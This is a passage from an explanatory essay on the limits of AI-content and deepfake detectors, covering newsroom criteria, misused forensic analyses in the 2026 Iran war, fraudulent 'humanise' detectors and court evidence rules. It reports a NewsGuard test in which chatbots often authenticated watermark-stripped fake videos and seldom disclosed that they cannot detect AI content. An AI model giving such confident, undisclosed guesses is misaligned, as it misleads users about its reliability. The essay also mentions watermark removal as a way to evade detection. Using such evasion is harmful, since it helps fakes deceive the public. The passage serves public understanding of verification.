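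That kind of help is in demand. In a third of the cases the Force received in 2024, politicians were trying to discredit genuine material by calling it AI-generated.

Opening the best detectors to everyone would help newsrooms like GHOne, but it would also help people trying to evade detection, as public watermark checkers do. Giving access to vetted journalists and election officials is a sensible compromise, though a few dozen volunteers can't meet worldwide demand.

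WITNESS has turned its experience into six criteria for useful detectors, set out in anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*.

| Criterion | What a useful tool does | A case or complaint behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on real files | Copes with noise, compression and unusual formats | Tools could not judge a blurry clip that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine |
| Explanation | Shows where a file looks altered and what the tool can't assess | Fact-checkers often can't interpret a confidence score |
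| Access | Suits users with little money, bandwidth or technical skill | One voice tool required its users to program in Python |
| Fairness | Works across languages, accents and skin tones | Dark skin and heavy compression made a Ghanaian politician's video hard to judge |
| Durability | Gets regular updates, and its makers withdraw it when these end | Some teams updated their models after noisy recordings arrived from Sudan, India and Nigeria |
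| Fit with other checks | Adds evidence to an investigation without claiming to settle it | Detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier, so experts checked it by hand |

The list is a good guide to questions a newsroom should ask a vendor, but it sets no pass mark. A tool could do well on all the criteria except the first and still be wrong too often to use.

### Verdicts without expertise

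Many people who use a detector have nobody to tell them when to distrust it. Journalists in Mexico ran two versions of a picture of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo through several public tools. The tools contradicted one another, and one flagged the original photograph as manipulated. The Force's experts, using better tools, identified the fake. Poynter (2024) tried four free tools on the Biden robocall, and only one rated it as likely AI-generated.

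During the war in Iran in 2026, people used what looked like forensic analysis to discredit genuine pictures. On March 1, Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on a square in Tehran for a state-affiliated news outlet. An X user then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures, with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that the pictures were AI-generated. One specialist thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated (anlen and Alimardani, 2026, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*). A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, which was much better evidence about the pictures' authenticity than any heatmap.

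Eight days later, another X account used a real technique, error level analysis, to cast doubt on a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. The technique resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes, because an edited area may change differently from the rest. But the account analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, which has its own compression, so the map could not show whether anyone had altered the original. The thread got more than 600,000 views.

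Even a correct verdict can mislead. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes genuine photographs that people had "enhanced" with AI. A detector may rightly flag such a picture, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the event never happened. A video can also mislead without being AI-generated. In May 2025, people claimed that a video of Palestinians cheering for food at a US- and Israeli-backed aid site was AI-generated. Hany Farid found no sign of that, but Alimardani and Rigot argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) that the video still misled viewers by suggesting that Palestinians welcomed the operation.

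Chatbots are the most convenient checkers and among the least reliable. In *AI Fools Itself*, a test for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool and uploaded the videos to three chatbots. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot.

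| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark | Answers that disclosed it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

In one case, all three authenticated a fake video of an airline employee throwing a passenger off a plane over a "Make America Great Again" hat. In another, Grok mistook the Sora logo for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News".

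The failure rate is a poor measure of harm because it counts refusals as failures, and a refusal misleads nobody. A chatbot that declined to judge any of the videos would have had a 100% failure rate. The disclosure figures are more worrying because they suggest that users seldom learned that the chatbot was guessing. The test included no genuine videos, so it did not measure false alarms. Newer models may do better than those of January 2026.

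Some detectors are fraudulent. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* describes three websites that claimed to detect AI-written text. They flagged human writing in four languages as AI-generated, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic, and offered to "humanise" it for a fee. Two seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggests their results were scripted. In 2026, pro-government influencers in Hungary circulated screenshots from one of the sites, JustDone, to support a false claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document. A fake image detector would be just as easy to build, and screenshots of its results would look just as official.

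### Confidence in whatever passes

Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. On this view, a tool can do harm even if it never flags a genuine file as fake.

How often a passed file turns out to be fake depends on how many fakes the tool misses. Suppose half of 100 doubtful files are fake, and a watermark check catches 43% of the fakes, as in the earlier example, with no false alarms. About 79 files would pass, and 28 or 29 of those would be fake. Someone who treated every passed file as genuine would be wrong about more than a third of them. If ChatGPT's result in the NewsGuard test held for these files, it would catch only about four of the 50 fakes, and 48% of the files it passed would be fake.

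As with AI labels, the harm depends on how much more people trust whatever passes. Suppose they would otherwise believe half of all fakes, and that they disbelieve everything the tool flags. If c is the share of fakes it catches and u the rise in belief in the fakes it misses, the tool does net harm when

(1 − c) × u > c × 50 percentage points

Ziv's argument holds against the watermark check only if belief in missed fakes rises by about 38 points, which is unlikely. Against the chatbot, a rise of about four points would be enough. The argument is therefore strong against chatbots and much weaker against a watermark reader that catches a good share of fakes.

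Checking an audio clip for a watermark and then running a detector may help less than people expect. A detector with the weakness described in *The Watermark Shortcut* can miss a fake once someone removes its watermark, so that one change could make the clip pass both checks.

People defer to detectors' verdicts, including wrong ones. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked about 15,000 people to tell real videos from deepfakes. Participants who saw a detector's prediction were more accurate than either unaided people or the detector alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. Similarly, Clark and Lewandowsky's participants relied less on a genuine confession after reading a false warning that it was a deepfake.

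### In court

In 2025 the Force examined a video from a legal case against protesters in Georgia. A tool flagged it as AI, but the experts found that the cause was ordinary editing. Someone had blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle around a detail. A judge who saw only the score might have thrown out a genuine recording or suspected a forgery.

Under Rule 901 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers a video must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The person who filmed it or someone who saw the event can testify to that. The other side can then challenge the video in front of the jury.

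Federal advisers have debated since October 2023 whether deepfakes require a stricter rule. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, reports that in May 2025 they decided against a change for the time being, because courts already had methods for judging authenticity and had seen few deepfakes. They kept a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve. Under the draft, a challenger would first have to produce evidence, not merely claim, that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

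Another draft, Rule 707, went out for public comment in August 2025. It would hold machine output offered without an expert, including a detector score, to the reliability standard for expert testimony.

Pfefferkorn reports that defendants in Washington, Pennsylvania and California tried to dismiss incriminating videos as possible fakes, but all failed. Attempts to introduce deepfakes as evidence seem to be rare and easy to expose, perhaps because lawyers risk their careers by offering false evidence. The known cases may understate the problem, though, because a fake that fooled everyone in court would not be counted.

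Witnesses and custody records often count for more than a detector score because the other side can test them. A lawyer can ask a witness where she stood and what she saw. A custody record lists everyone who has held the file, so a challenger has to explain who could have altered it and when. A score is much harder to question, and another tool may well give a different one, as the Mexican journalists found.

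This kind of proof is hardest to get where it matters most. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, people in Shiraz photographed blood on the pavement without raising their phones, in case guards saw them. A custody record with their names on it could have put them in prison. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let a witness encrypt a recording and control its identifying data. These can protect the file and the witness until a court is ready to hear the case, although somebody will probably have to testify eventually.

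### When a verdict improved a decision

A detector's score is more useful when the institution has tested the tool on its own files. A newsroom could try a detector on 50 genuine recordings of local politicians, sent through the messaging app its sources use, along with some known fakes. If the detector flagged none of the genuine recordings, its false alarm rate on such files could still be as high as about 6%, but that estimate would be far more useful than a vendor's figure for clean studio audio.

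Human review has caught mistakes that would otherwise have reached the public. When a detector flagged a recording of Ghana's president before the 2024 election, the Force's experts recognised the result as a false positive. Review isn't always possible, however. When a human rights group submitted very graphic footage, some experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools alone, though several tools gave the same result.

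Other evidence often matters more than a detector's result. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister posted a video that seemed to show a precise strike on the gates of Evin prison in Tehran. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the video contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article, and that the Force's analysis supported the conclusion that the video was probably AI-made. The old images would be persuasive evidence even without a detector.

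Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the verdict. BOOM could publish its findings about the Maharashtra recordings, but it could not delete the BJP's posts or postpone the vote. The New York Times could defend its photograph but could not reach everyone who had seen the false analysis. Rest of World, by contrast, controlled the decision it was trying to make. The experts gave it good reason to accept neither Thiagarajan's claim that both clips were fake nor Annamalai's claim that both were real.
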